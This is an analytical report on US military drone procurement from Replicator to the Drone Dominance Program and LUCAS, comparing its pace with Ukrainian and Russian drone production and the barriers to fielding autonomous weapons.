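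The other reading is that Replicator needed a permanent organisation and is now getting one. It had no budget line of its own and relied heavily on Hicks. *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, argued in May that creating even a sub-unified command marks a mission as permanent, "not a pilot program, not a task force". A command keeps working when a deputy secretary leaves. It can also write doctrine and train units, both of which Steckler found missing from Replicator. A sergeant who specialises in drones could expect a career in it.

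CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan*, written before AutoWarCom, criticises the habit of creating a command because a mission lacks advocates. The Pentagon has many important missions, but only so many senior officers can take part in its top-level decisions. A 1986 law also separated the commanders who fight from the service chiefs who equip them, and CSIS warns against blurring the two roles. AutoWarCom would deliberately combine them. But Special Operations Command has done so for decades, which suggests that the combination can work for a specialised force.

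The second reading is the more convincing account of what Replicator lacked, but so far the permanent home exists mainly in memos. A command could settle who pays for drones and who trains with them. It would not by itself speed up production or get rival companies' drones to work together, two problems that also held Replicator back. Its funding is also uncertain. The Senate committee's $3 billion may matter more to AutoWarCom's future than the $54.6 billion request, because money in the regular budget is easier to renew each year. Without that money, the new command might have to look for funds in the services' budgets, as Hicks did in 2023.

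## Buying small attack drones by competition in 2026

While Hegseth was rearranging the Pentagon's drone offices, the Drone Dominance Program kept buying drones. It buys small one-way attack drones, mostly FPV models like those that Ukraine and Russia fly. It also started with something Replicator lacked, its own money: about $1 billion from the reconciliation law of July 2025. DIU runs the programme, and the website of the Drone Dominance Program describes four rounds, about six months apart. Each round follows the same steps:

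1. Companies enter their drones, and officials narrow the field.
2. Soldiers, marines and special operations troops fly the drones in a trial that the Pentagon calls a Gauntlet.
3. The Pentagon publishes a ranking, and the companies near the top get the largest orders.
4. The companies deliver in two batches and receive payment on delivery.
5. The next round begins, with harder tests, larger orders and fewer winners.

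A company that delivers early may get a bonus order, while one that delivers late may be paid less per drone or lose its order, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Companies that lose can enter again six months later. Travis Metz, who leads the programme, expects three or four large producers of basic attack drones to remain at the end, Zoldi reported in *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*.

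### From 340,000 drones to 200,000

In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to buy about 340,000 drones over two years (Lopez, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, 2025). Between the first round and the last, the order would grow from 30,000 drones to 150,000, and the price per drone would fall from $5,000 to $2,300.

By February the target had fallen from 300,000 drones to "over 200,000." In their written testimony to the Senate, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026) said they intended to buy that many by January 2028 for $1.1 billion. They did not explain the change, and some later reports still used the old figure.

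Price is a likely reason for the new target. The first plan worked only if the drones cost about $2,900 on average. With a target of 200,000, the Pentagon can pay $5,500 each, more than its first-round limit, so it can reach the target even if prices never fall.

Prices have not fallen much so far. The second round's price limits were $5,500 for a long-range drone and $4,500 for a short-range one, or just over $5,000 on average at the planned quantities. DIU wrote in September that the new drones were cheaper than the first ones. But according to the research firm Sacra, the Californian start-up Neros received more than $100 million for 14,000 drones with explosive payloads, or over $7,000 each. The explosives account for some of that price. In a separate purchase, the Marine Corps paid Neros about $2,125 per drone.

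Officials have also raised their target price. In March, Metz told senators he wanted to finish below $2,000 per drone, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD placing first Drone Dominance orders this week*. By June the goal was about $3,000. Metz estimated that Ukraine paid between $500 and $1,500 for similar drones.

### The first two rounds

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Fort Benning, Georgia, February to March 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, August 2026 |
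| Entrants | 25 invited companies | 49 companies in a qualifier, 19 in the trial |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operators' training | 2 hours | 4 days |
| Jamming | None | Continuous |
| Long-distance result | 24 percent of drones reached 10 km | All 11 designs tested reached 15 km |
| Planned order | 30,000 | About 60,000 |

At Fort Benning, operators first had to hit a target 10 km (about 6 miles) away, then attack targets among buildings, including one inside a room. Companies could earn extra points in a live-fire test with their own pilots. The final score combined performance in these missions, the operators' opinions and an assessment of how many drones each company could make. Metz said the operators' answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", matched all the other results.

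Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall, came first with 99.3 points. Neros came second with 87.5, and the other nine winners scored between 70 and 80.3. Skycutter's drone trails a fibre-optic cable up to 12 miles long, which carries its video and control signals. Radio jamming can't break this connection, but the cable adds weight and can snag.

The cable probably helped at Fort Benning even without jamming, because pine trees along the long-distance course weakened radio signals. Officials warned that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry" (DefenseScoop, *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The ranking reflected the drones' performance in particular missions, and a drone that flies far may be poor at entering a building.

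The second round therefore had separate contests for long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting. A qualifier in June eliminated 30 of the 49 companies. Those eliminated included AeroVironment, which makes Replicator's Switchblade, and Performance Drone Works, which makes its C-100 scout, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*. Two first-round winners also failed to qualify. The remaining companies then had about five weeks to build 120 drones of each competing design. Any company that delivered late or incomplete orders would be disqualified before the trial began.

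Task Force 401, the counter-drone task force, was to jam the drones at Fort Carson, and the operators flew both day and night. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-range contest (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Neros won the close-quarters contest and came third at long range.

DIU was comparing different things in the jump from 24 percent at 10 km to every design at 15 km. The first figure is a share of individual drones, while the second counts designs, and a design might qualify even if some of its drones fell short. The qualifier had also removed weaker entrants, short-range drones had their own contest, and the operators had much more training. Still, the drones flew farther despite jamming, so they had probably improved a good deal in six months.

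The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). An extra round for drones that drop bombs was due to begin in October. The third main round should follow in spring 2027 and the fourth that autumn.

### How many drones had arrived

The first-round winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In the latest public count, from Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026), they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 by 25 August, more than five months after the results. Only three of the 11 companies had finished: Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones. Most of the others had delivered about half, and Perennial, which had taken over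 the third-place order from a related company, Napatree, had delivered none.

Reports give three different totals for the first round's orders:

- 30,000 was the plan, with up to 12 winners. Metz still gave it in June as the number ordered.
- 20,000 was the total on the programme's website in early June, when 10 of the 11 winners had contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones*.
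- 22,320 was the total in August. The extra 2,320 lies exactly halfway between the second-place and fourth-place orders, so it is almost certainly the missing third-place order.

Neros also received a bonus order for 2,000 drones, which the August total seems to leave out. Adding them brings the total to 24,320, still well short of 30,000.

Delivery is only the third of the five stages of a purchase. By early June the companies had shipped 2,960 drones, but the Pentagon had accepted only 1,040, all from Neros. In August it still had not accepted any of the drones delivered by Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones, even though the last of these had delivered its full order of 2,000. The inspectors may have found faulty or forbidden parts, or they may have been slow.

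The number fielded is harder to establish. Metz told senators in March that the first drones would go to about 17 units for training exercises and the services would work out how to use and maintain them. Hegseth wanted every squad to have small attack drones by the end of September 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, 8,880 of the first round's drones had not been delivered.

In November, the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East. More than 24,000 of these were for stopping drones, and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The Pentagon described the attack drones as "deep-strike" weapons, so they are probably larger than most of those in the Drone Dominance Program. The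 25,000 figure is much larger than the August count, but it is not an update of it.

### Motors, batteries and the ban on Chinese parts

Inside Unmanned Systems blames the delays on a shortage of parts that American law allows in military drones. China makes cheap drone parts in enormous quantities, but the law bars the Pentagon from buying drones with certain Chinese components. When 11 companies needed permitted motors, batteries, sensors, navigation systems and chips at the same time, there weren't enough for all of them.

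The deliveries fit this explanation. Ukrainian Defense Drones, which makes most of its own parts, including circuit boards and antennas, finished its deliveries. So did Neros, which buys all its electronics in the United States. Skycutter had not finished, although its partner Skyfall builds more than a million drones a year, which suggests that skill at assembling drones was not enough. But nobody has published a company-by-company account of what caused the delays.

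The shortage may get worse because the rules are getting stricter. The first round allowed some Chinese parts, but the Pentagon decided to exclude drones with Chinese motors or batteries from the second. In April it published a schedule of further restrictions on magnets, circuit boards, semiconductors and the mineral germanium, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*.

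The brushless motors in small drones need rare-earth magnets, and China has already restricted exports of those magnets in peacetime. An American motor factory that uses Chinese magnets is still vulnerable to those restrictions. Fibre-optic cable is also a problem, because a spool can cost $100 or $1,000 depending on the country it comes from. The $1,000 spool would use up nearly a fifth of the $5,500 allowed for a long-range drone.

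West and Metz expected the first order to strain suppliers. They wanted to use it to learn where parts were scarce, so that other Pentagon offices could help pay for new factories. One of those offices has since lent Performance Drone Works $800 million to make motors, power systems, cameras and other components. The loan is nearly three-quarters the size of the whole Drone Dominance budget. The company had won no orders in the first round, although officials had praised its production capacity. The Army is also trying to start making its own parts through a project called SkyFoundry.

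Ukraine's experience suggests that manufacturers can reduce their dependence on China fairly quickly. China's share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell from 90 percent in early 2024 to 38 percent by mid-2025, according to a Ukrainian institute quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. European suppliers filled most of the gap. The Pentagon is asking manufacturers to depend even less on Chinese parts. It is hard to predict how soon American factories can do so, because public data on their capacity has large gaps, as CSET's *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market* notes.

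### Can deliveries reach 200,000 by January 2028?

From early March, when the results were announced, to 25 August, companies delivered about 2,400 drones a month. Reaching 200,000 by 1 January 2028 would require another 186,560 in just over 16 months, or about 11,500 a month, nearly five times the average so far.

But deliveries were speeding up. About 10,500 of the 13,440 drones arrived between early June and late August, or around 4,000 a month. At that rate, about 27,000 would have arrived by early December. The Pentagon would then need more than 13,000 a month through 2027, over three times the earlier rate.

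Manufacturers may be able to assemble enough drones. Neros made about 2,500 a month in 2025 and has since moved into a much larger factory, where it aims to make a million a year by 2028, according to TechRadar. That would be more than 80,000 a month, far more than the Drone Dominance Program needs. But this is only the company's goal, and Neros also supplies Ukraine and has a separate Army contract worth up to $500 million. Neros would also need many more permitted motors and batteries.

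If the fourth round takes place in autumn 2027 and its winners get as long to deliver as the first round's did, many of their drones will arrive after January 2028. The first three rounds would then have to supply nearly all of the 200,000. The first two account for about 84,000 if the second-round orders match the plan, so the third would have to supply about 116,000.

West and Metz promised to "purchase" the drones by January 2028. In June the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) used the word "field" instead and gave 2027 as the date. The program looks able to order 200,000 by then, because the budget allows it and the fourth round could make up the difference, but it seems unlikely to get that many into trained units at the rates seen so far.

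### A simpler purchase than Replicator

The Drone Dominance Program delivered 13,440 drones less than nine months after asking companies for information, while Replicator had delivered hundreds in two years. The difference in dollar value is small, however, because most of Replicator's drones were Switchblades. Five hundred Switchblades cost at least $50 million, and 13,440 small drones at $5,000 each cost about $67 million.

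The newer programme was also technically easier. Replicator included boats and underwater vehicles, and its drones were supposed to coordinate with one another. The first Drone Dominance orders were all for small flying drones that one operator can use without connecting them to anything else. Several makers already had experience from Ukraine, and the Marines and Army were buying Neros's model before the competition. These drones still have a short range. Even in the long-range contest, the targets were only about 20 km away, half as far as a Switchblade can fly from its operator.

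Some of the speed comes from how the programme buys drones. Hicks depended on the services for nominations and money. The Drone Dominance Program can pay for drones itself and choose them by their results, so an unfamiliar company can beat an established one like AeroVironment. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who helps run the tests, contrasted this with giving one company a ten-year contract. "I'm doing a competition every six months," he said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*.

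This arrangement lasts only as long as the special funding. After that, the Pentagon expects the services to buy small drones from their regular budgets. The Army, at least, seems willing, since its officials say they want to raise annual purchases from around 50,000 drones to at least a million within about two years.

### More drones, but not necessarily more autonomy

A programme can buy 200,000 drones without any of them being autonomous. The second round required only a drone that a person could fly by hand. Companies could gain an advantage by adding software that recognises targets, searches an area without satellite navigation or lets one person control several drones.

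Neros's winning drone, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target the operator has chosen, even if it loses its radio link. Skycutter's drone avoids that problem by using a cable, which lets the operator steer until impact, so it needs no software to finish the attack. If the Pentagon bought 10,000 more cable-controlled drones, it would have more weapons and need more of its pilots' time, but the drones would be no more autonomous.

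Later rounds should push companies towards autonomy, since the Pentagon plans to test whether one operator can control several drones at once. But lower price limits could discourage it, because companies may prefer to leave out extra software and sensors to save money. Skyfall's simplest daytime drone costs about $300, while versions with features such as night vision, fibre-optic cable or computer vision cost up to about $1,500.

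## How war changed the pace, from Ukraine in 2022 to Iran in 2026

Ukraine had almost no FPV drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022. It made about 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones that year and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. Ukraine achieved this in three years while under attack, so perhaps Replicator was slow mainly because of peacetime habits, such as waiting for budgets and protecting older programmes. The wars in Ukraine and Iran offer a partial test of that explanation.

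### Ukrainian production since 2022

| Year | All drones produced | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 3,000 to 5,000 produced |
| 2023 | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | About 1.2 million supplied to the armed forces |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 3 million supplied to the armed forces |
| 2026 | 5 to 10 million, depending on the source | |

The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), which also cites an American figure of 100,000 combat drones a year. The 2024 figure for FPV drones follows from *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025), which reported that supplies had grown almost two and a half times in a year.

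Estimates of Ukraine's drone production for 2026 differ widely. In January a deputy defence minister planned for 7 million drones. By July President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and would reach 20 million (President of Ukraine, *The President*, 2026). TechRadar expected 5 or 6 million.

Purchases provide a rough check on Zelenskyy's and TechRadar's figures. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by October as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of about 270 percent, not 370, and it covers deliveries to one buyer rather than all production. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so the same growth over a full year would bring it to almost 9 million. Production grew by less if the agency took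 over purchases that other buyers used to make, as it may have done. Even so, the deliveries fit Zelenskyy's figure better than TechRadar's.

Even in wartime, money limited how many uncrewed systems Ukraine built. In June 2025 Zelenskyy said the country could make about 8 million a year but could not afford to, as Janes reported. It made about half that many in 2025, even though the state had budgeted roughly $23.5 billion for Ukrainian-made drones, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2025). Replicator's two-year budget was less than a twentieth of that amount.

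### What Ukraine could do that the Pentagon could not

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, Steckler writes. Troops do much of the remaining testing in combat, and one soldier told him that they stop using a system if something goes wrong.

This works because the drones are cheap and there are plenty of other designs. If a brigade gets 100 bad FPV drones at $400 each, Ukraine has wasted $40,000, less than half the price of one Switchblade 600. The brigade also discovers the problem within days because it is fighting every day, whereas an American unit in peacetime could use a faulty drone for a year without testing it against Russian jamming.

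Senior Ukrainian officers at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because the drones seemed too crude. They accepted them when troops at the front needed the drones to avoid losing more ground.

Low wages helped too, though probably less than cheap parts. One electronics manufacturer in Kyiv told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns. If a worker needs five hours to assemble a drone and works 160 hours a month, labour costs about $16 per drone in Ukraine and $156 in the United States. That $140 difference is small next to the gap between a $400 Ukrainian drone and the $2,125 per drone that the Marine Corps paid Neros.

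Much of the rest comes from parts, whose prices also include the wages of the people who make them. Ukraine can buy the Chinese motors and batteries that American law restricts. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive". Judging by the prices above, the factor is about five, so the claim is probably an exaggeration, at least for finished drones.

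The Pentagon could copy Ukraine's quick approvals for small drones, and the Drone Dominance trials are a step in that direction. But it cannot match Ukraine's low wages, and buying Chinese parts would leave it dependent on the country it most wants to deter.

### Rubicon, Russia's drone organisation

Russia also makes drones in large numbers, but estimates of its output vary even more. Ukraine's General Staff said in April that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones of all kinds a year.

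On 2 August 2024 Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, ordered the creation of the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies. Until then volunteers had paid for some of Russia's most inventive drone projects, and what one unit learned often did not reach others. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes how Belousov put the whole cycle into one organisation:

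- Buying: Rubicon gets drones directly from manufacturers and tells them what to fix.
- Tactics: its combat detachments try out new equipment and methods, and its analysts study the results.
- Training: it has its own instructors and also teaches crews from ordinary units.
- Fighting: its detachments reinforce the most important parts of the front, where they hunt Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles.

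If Ukrainian jammers block a Rubicon crew's drones, the crew can ask the manufacturer for a different radio, test the new version in combat and teach other units how to use it. Under Replicator, one service would have managed the contract, DIU would have handled the shared software, and the unit would have had to work out its own tactics.

Rubicon had eight detachments by April 2025, and some had already helped Russia retake the part of its Kursk region that Ukraine held. It grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. Its attacks on supply routes helped Russian troops advance in eastern Ukraine but have not produced a breakthrough.

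Rubicon's growth also weakened ordinary regiments, because it could take their drone teams, and it lowered its standards to find enough recruits. Ukraine's elite drone brigades had weakened ordinary units in the same way. Rubicon's first commander has since moved to a rival drone brigade with about 600 of Rubicon's people, and there have been several attempts to remove or shrink its research centre. Major General Marks, the director of DAWG, did not mention these problems when he held Rubicon up to the Senate as an example.

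Russia had also been fighting for more than 29 months before Belousov created Rubicon, although the war had made the need for such an organisation obvious.

### LUCAS and the Fire Scout

The United States also fielded a drone quickly: LUCAS, a one-way attack drone made by SpektreWorks. Its reported range is 500 miles (DefenseScoop, 2026), about 20 times that of a Switchblade 600. The older MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that the Navy bought to watch for enemies and help find targets, took much longer to field.

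| | Fire Scout | LUCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | Urgent military request, 2011 | Public unveiling at the Pentagon, July 2025 |
| Contract | $262 million, 2012 | About $30 million, summer 2025 |
| Early progress | First flight in 2013 | First squadron in the Middle East by 3 December 2025 |
| Ready for use | Cleared for operations in 2019 | First combat on 28 February 2026 |
| Afterwards | Navy decided to retire it in 2024 | Pentagon planned mass production |

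*U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), an official release from US Central Command (CENTCOM), gives the date of the first LUCAS squadron. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, reports that the command confirmed the drone's first combat use on the day the United States began its strikes on Iran. The transcript of an early March Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026) also describes it as the first time America had used such drones in combat.

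LUCAS was therefore in the region almost three months before the war with Iran began. The Pentagon moved quickly in peacetime, helped by an order from Hegseth, a simple weapon and a small contract. The Fire Scout, by contrast, began with an urgent request while American troops were fighting in Afghanistan. It flew within about a year of the contract, then spent six more years in development and testing. The Navy needed a helicopter it could fly repeatedly, unlike the single-use LUCAS.

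SpektreWorks also started from a proven design, Iran's Shahed-136, which American engineers had reverse-engineered. The company already had a LUCAS to show at the Pentagon in July 2025, so the seven months from unveiling to combat leave out much of the development. A Reuters report in Deccan Herald puts the price at about $35,000, though other reports go up to $55,000.

Nobody has published the number of LUCAS drones used in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said his forces had launched "countless" one-way attack drones, but the command declined to give Aerospace America details. In April he said "hundreds of U.S. drones" were taking part in the war, but he was counting all kinds, including boats and ground vehicles.

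The $30 million contract would buy at most 857 drones at $35,000 each, or 545 at $55,000. That puts LUCAS in the hundreds, like Replicator, unless the Pentagon placed other orders before the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that nobody was mass-producing LUCAS before the war, according to DefenseScoop.

The Pentagon's plan to mass-produce the LUCAS attack drone came in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). The government owns the design, so it can hire other manufacturers, and in November it was still exploring ways to do so. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a $9 million contract that requires the robotics company Machina to prove it can build the drones at remote sites.

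Cooper called LUCAS "indispensable" when TWZ asked about its effectiveness. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs at least $2 million, enough to buy 57 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each, and using LUCAS against easier targets saves scarce missiles. But each drone carries only about 18 kilograms of explosives. Retired Rear Admiral Lorin Selby told Aerospace America that a commander would send one against the radar protecting a bunker, not the bunker itself. Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer who wrote a book on drone warfare, thought it was too early to judge LUCAS's effectiveness from public reports.

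### Eight barriers, and what a major war would change

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example. He expects a total war against an equal opponent such as China to reduce most of them, some much more than others.

| Barrier | Example | What he expects in a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Small drones cannot carry powerful computers | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
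| Culture | Officers prefer the weapons they built their careers on | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Contract rules and split responsibilities | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Late budgets, and lawmakers who protect local jobs | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Too few permitted motors, batteries and chips | More production, but shortages of the scarcest parts would continue |
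| Testing | Years of trials | Shorter trials, with some minimum level of safety |
| Integration | Training, radio frequencies, crowded airspace | Still difficult and slow |
| Oversight | A commander must approve a strike | Faster approval, but people would still decide |

For politics and bureaucracy, he points to the Second World War. Within weeks of Pearl Harbor, the United States had a War Production Board with broad powers over industry. But the country had already spent two years supporting its allies without joining the fighting, and rushing still caused losses. The Army Air Forces put the B-29 bomber into production before finishing its tests, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

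Smaller wars may not have the same effect. American troops in Iraq waited years for enough mine-resistant vehicles before Robert Gates forced the purchase through, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delay. Wartime progress can also fade. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq paired drones with Apache helicopters, and one commander said this raised the mission success rate from 80 to as much as 95 percent. Ten years later the general in charge of Army aviation training argued against buying many more drones, because they would start "taking away from manned platforms".

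The list helps show how much of Replicator's delay was peacetime habit. Hicks waited about seven months for a defence budget, and the services insisted on their existing contracts. A major war would probably have removed both problems. If she could have ordered Switchblades on the day she announced Replicator, AeroVironment might have had seven more months to deliver them. That would have added 280 drones at its lower rate of 40 a month, or 1,680 at its higher rate of 240. Only an addition close to 1,680 would have raised a total in the hundreds to 2,000.

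Quicker paperwork alone would therefore probably not have been enough, because AeroVironment reached the higher rate only after expanding production. A war would also have brought larger orders and more money for factories, but new factories take time to build. A declaration of war also would not have made rival companies' boats work together off California.

### Why money alone may not help

Two theories of how technology spreads help explain why the Pentagon has moved more slowly than Ukraine despite having far more money. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, developed the first, adoption-capacity theory. As Steckler summarises it, how fast a military adopts a technology depends on its money and its ability to make the internal changes needed to use that technology widely.

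Small drones cost little but require many such changes, so the theory predicts that a rich military with settled habits will adopt them slowly. It also predicts that the $54.6 billion requested for DAWG would have achieved little without new units, training and career paths. LUCAS fits the theory well, because Central Command needed only one new squadron and no existing unit had to give up its aircraft. Rubicon fits too, since Belousov built a new organisation instead of waiting for the old regiments to change.

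The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes about the "innovation fallacy", the mistake of assuming that whoever invents a technology will benefit most from it. He argues that the advantage goes to countries that can spread it widely. Iran's Shahed drone is a good example. Analysts believe Iran copied it from Israel's Harpy drone, but Russia has used Shaheds in far greater numbers against Ukraine. The United States later made its own copy of the Shahed.

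Ding's argument implies that, for the Pentagon, how many ordinary units can use a weapon matters more than how good the prototype is. The US Army's new attack drone course lasts three weeks and runs six times a year, while Ukraine has more than 30 drone training centres.

The two theories could lead to different advice about AutoWarCom. Horowitz's theory suggests that a new command should help, because it can change faster than the services can. Ding's theory gives reason to worry that the command will gather the best drone operators and leave everyone else behind, as happened with Rubicon. Neither theory gives a rate, so neither could have been used to predict whether Replicator would deliver hundreds of drones or thousands.

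### Cutting tests and losing trust

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts to its central testing office of nearly 74 percent in staff and 80 percent in budget. Less testing might save time, since the Fire Scout spent six years in development and testing, but two former directors of testing warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

Their warning suggests that skipping tests may slow adoption later. If a drone fails in its first battle, the crew stops trusting it and tells other units. Commanders leave it behind, and the manufacturer has to fix it and win back its users. Rushing can also make development take longer. Lockheed began testing the THAAD missile-defence system in 1995, and after years of failures it told Congress that hurried development and poor quality control were to blame. Troops did not receive the first system until 2008.

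The evidence that distrust slows adoption is weaker. Steckler's best example is a warship captain who delayed installing an AI-based update in 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. Steckler heard this from one unnamed official and blames a lack of doctrine and training more than a lack of testing. The Shadow drones that Army helicopter units left behind are no stronger evidence, because those units had better options and the Army had already used the Shadow for years.

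The right amount of testing also depends on the weapon. For a $2,000 drone with a pilot, a trial with ordinary soldiers and a working jammer may be enough. A machine that chooses targets or carries out a complex mission without a pilot needs much more, because it may behave well in a hundred trials and then fail in a situation they didn't cover. Ukraine's two-week approvals are mostly for cheap piloted drones. The Pentagon's cuts are riskier for autonomous weapons, and it has no daily combat to reveal what testers missed in them.

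### The easiest weapons to scale

Nearly all the drones counted in the Ukrainian and Russian totals need a human pilot. A workshop can build an FPV drone from motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and explosives. Because the pilot supplies the judgement, the workshop doesn't have to solve the recognition and coordination problems that troubled Replicator. The wartime figures show how fast a country can increase production of a simple weapon, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast it can field autonomous ones.

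Even within Ukraine, production has grown more slowly for machines that are harder to make work. The country makes tens of thousands of ground robots a year, according to its General Staff, compared with millions of FPV drones. A ground robot has to cross mud, craters and rubble that a drone can fly over. Lower demand may also explain part of the gap, though Ukraine has strong reasons to want more ground robots, since they can replace soldiers on some of the most dangerous jobs.

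Complex weapons can take a long time to field, even in a war for survival. In May 2023 the United States agreed that Ukraine should get F-16 fighter jets, and some of Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and lost aircraft in crashes linked to pilot error in the meantime. It took this long even though the F-16 was decades old and needed no new software or factory.

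## How much of the new force works without people

The wartime production totals count machines, which is only one of three ways to measure automation. The second is how much of a mission each machine performs without human control. The third is how many people the whole force needs, including those who launch, repair and supply the machines. A force with many machines can still need many people. Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, yet one FPV strike typically takes three to six people.

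Loose use of the word "autonomous" makes it harder to tell how much of the new force works without people. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* notes that people often apply the word to machines that only follow pre-programmed instructions. For example, a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no pilot, but a person chose the target before launch.

### One strike, from planning to resupply

Suppose a Ukrainian crew wants to hit a supply truck a few miles away in late 2026. The table shows who or what does each part of the job, with an uncrewed attack boat for comparison.

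| Part of the mission | Small attack drone | Uncrewed boat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | People, with software that shows where friendly drones are | People |
| Launch | People fit the battery and explosives | People prepare the boat and put it to sea |
| Navigation | Usually a pilot watching the camera | Usually a remote pilot, though some boats can cross open water alone |
| Choice of target | People, sometimes with software that marks possible targets | People |
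| Final approach | The pilot, or software for the last few hundred metres | Usually a remote pilot |
| Resupply and repair | People | People, normally in port |

The crew in the CSIS paper has a pilot for each drone, someone who monitors the sensors and the jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosives and a commander who decides whether to attack. They plan with Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, which volunteers started as a digital map in 2016. Delta now helps keep about 400 types of drone from interfering with one another.

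Navigation is hard to automate on FPV drones. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, an aircraft can compare its camera images with stored satellite images. Steckler writes that this works best at high altitude. FPV drones fly so low that there are no equivalent images to compare.

Operating without people is easier for boats in open water. Klare (2023) describes the Sea Hunter, an American prototype that can sail the open sea for months without a crew. CSIS writes that every uncrewed boat depends on a continuous link to an operator, which fits most attack missions but is too sweeping for such a voyage. Repairs are the bigger difficulty. Austin Gray of the boat-maker Blue Water Autonomy asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the engine's air intake. Sailors on a crewed ship would clear the mess and inspect the damage, but nobody has a good answer yet for an uncrewed one.

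### What the onboard software adds

The most successful onboard AI guides the drone at the end of its flight, when hills or jammers often cut the radio link. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it. Velhan reported in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that one popular module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, handles the last 400 to 500 metres. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a Ukrainian interceptor drone that can lock on from up to 2 km away, though its operator still confirms the target and presses a button marked "Intercept".

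The best-known figure for the effect comes from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which reports that guidance of this kind raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The report draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, according to The Decoder, so the figure is an informed estimate, not the result of a controlled trial. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the report, as writing that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

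Reported success rates vary by unit. Preliminary data from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 percent, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). Another brigade bought 100 TFL-1 modules and succeeded in about half of its first 20 combat uses, although the module had hit ten out of ten in early tests, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. With only 20 uses, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. A drone can also reach its target without destroying it, and Steckler writes that the precision of these strikes remains low.

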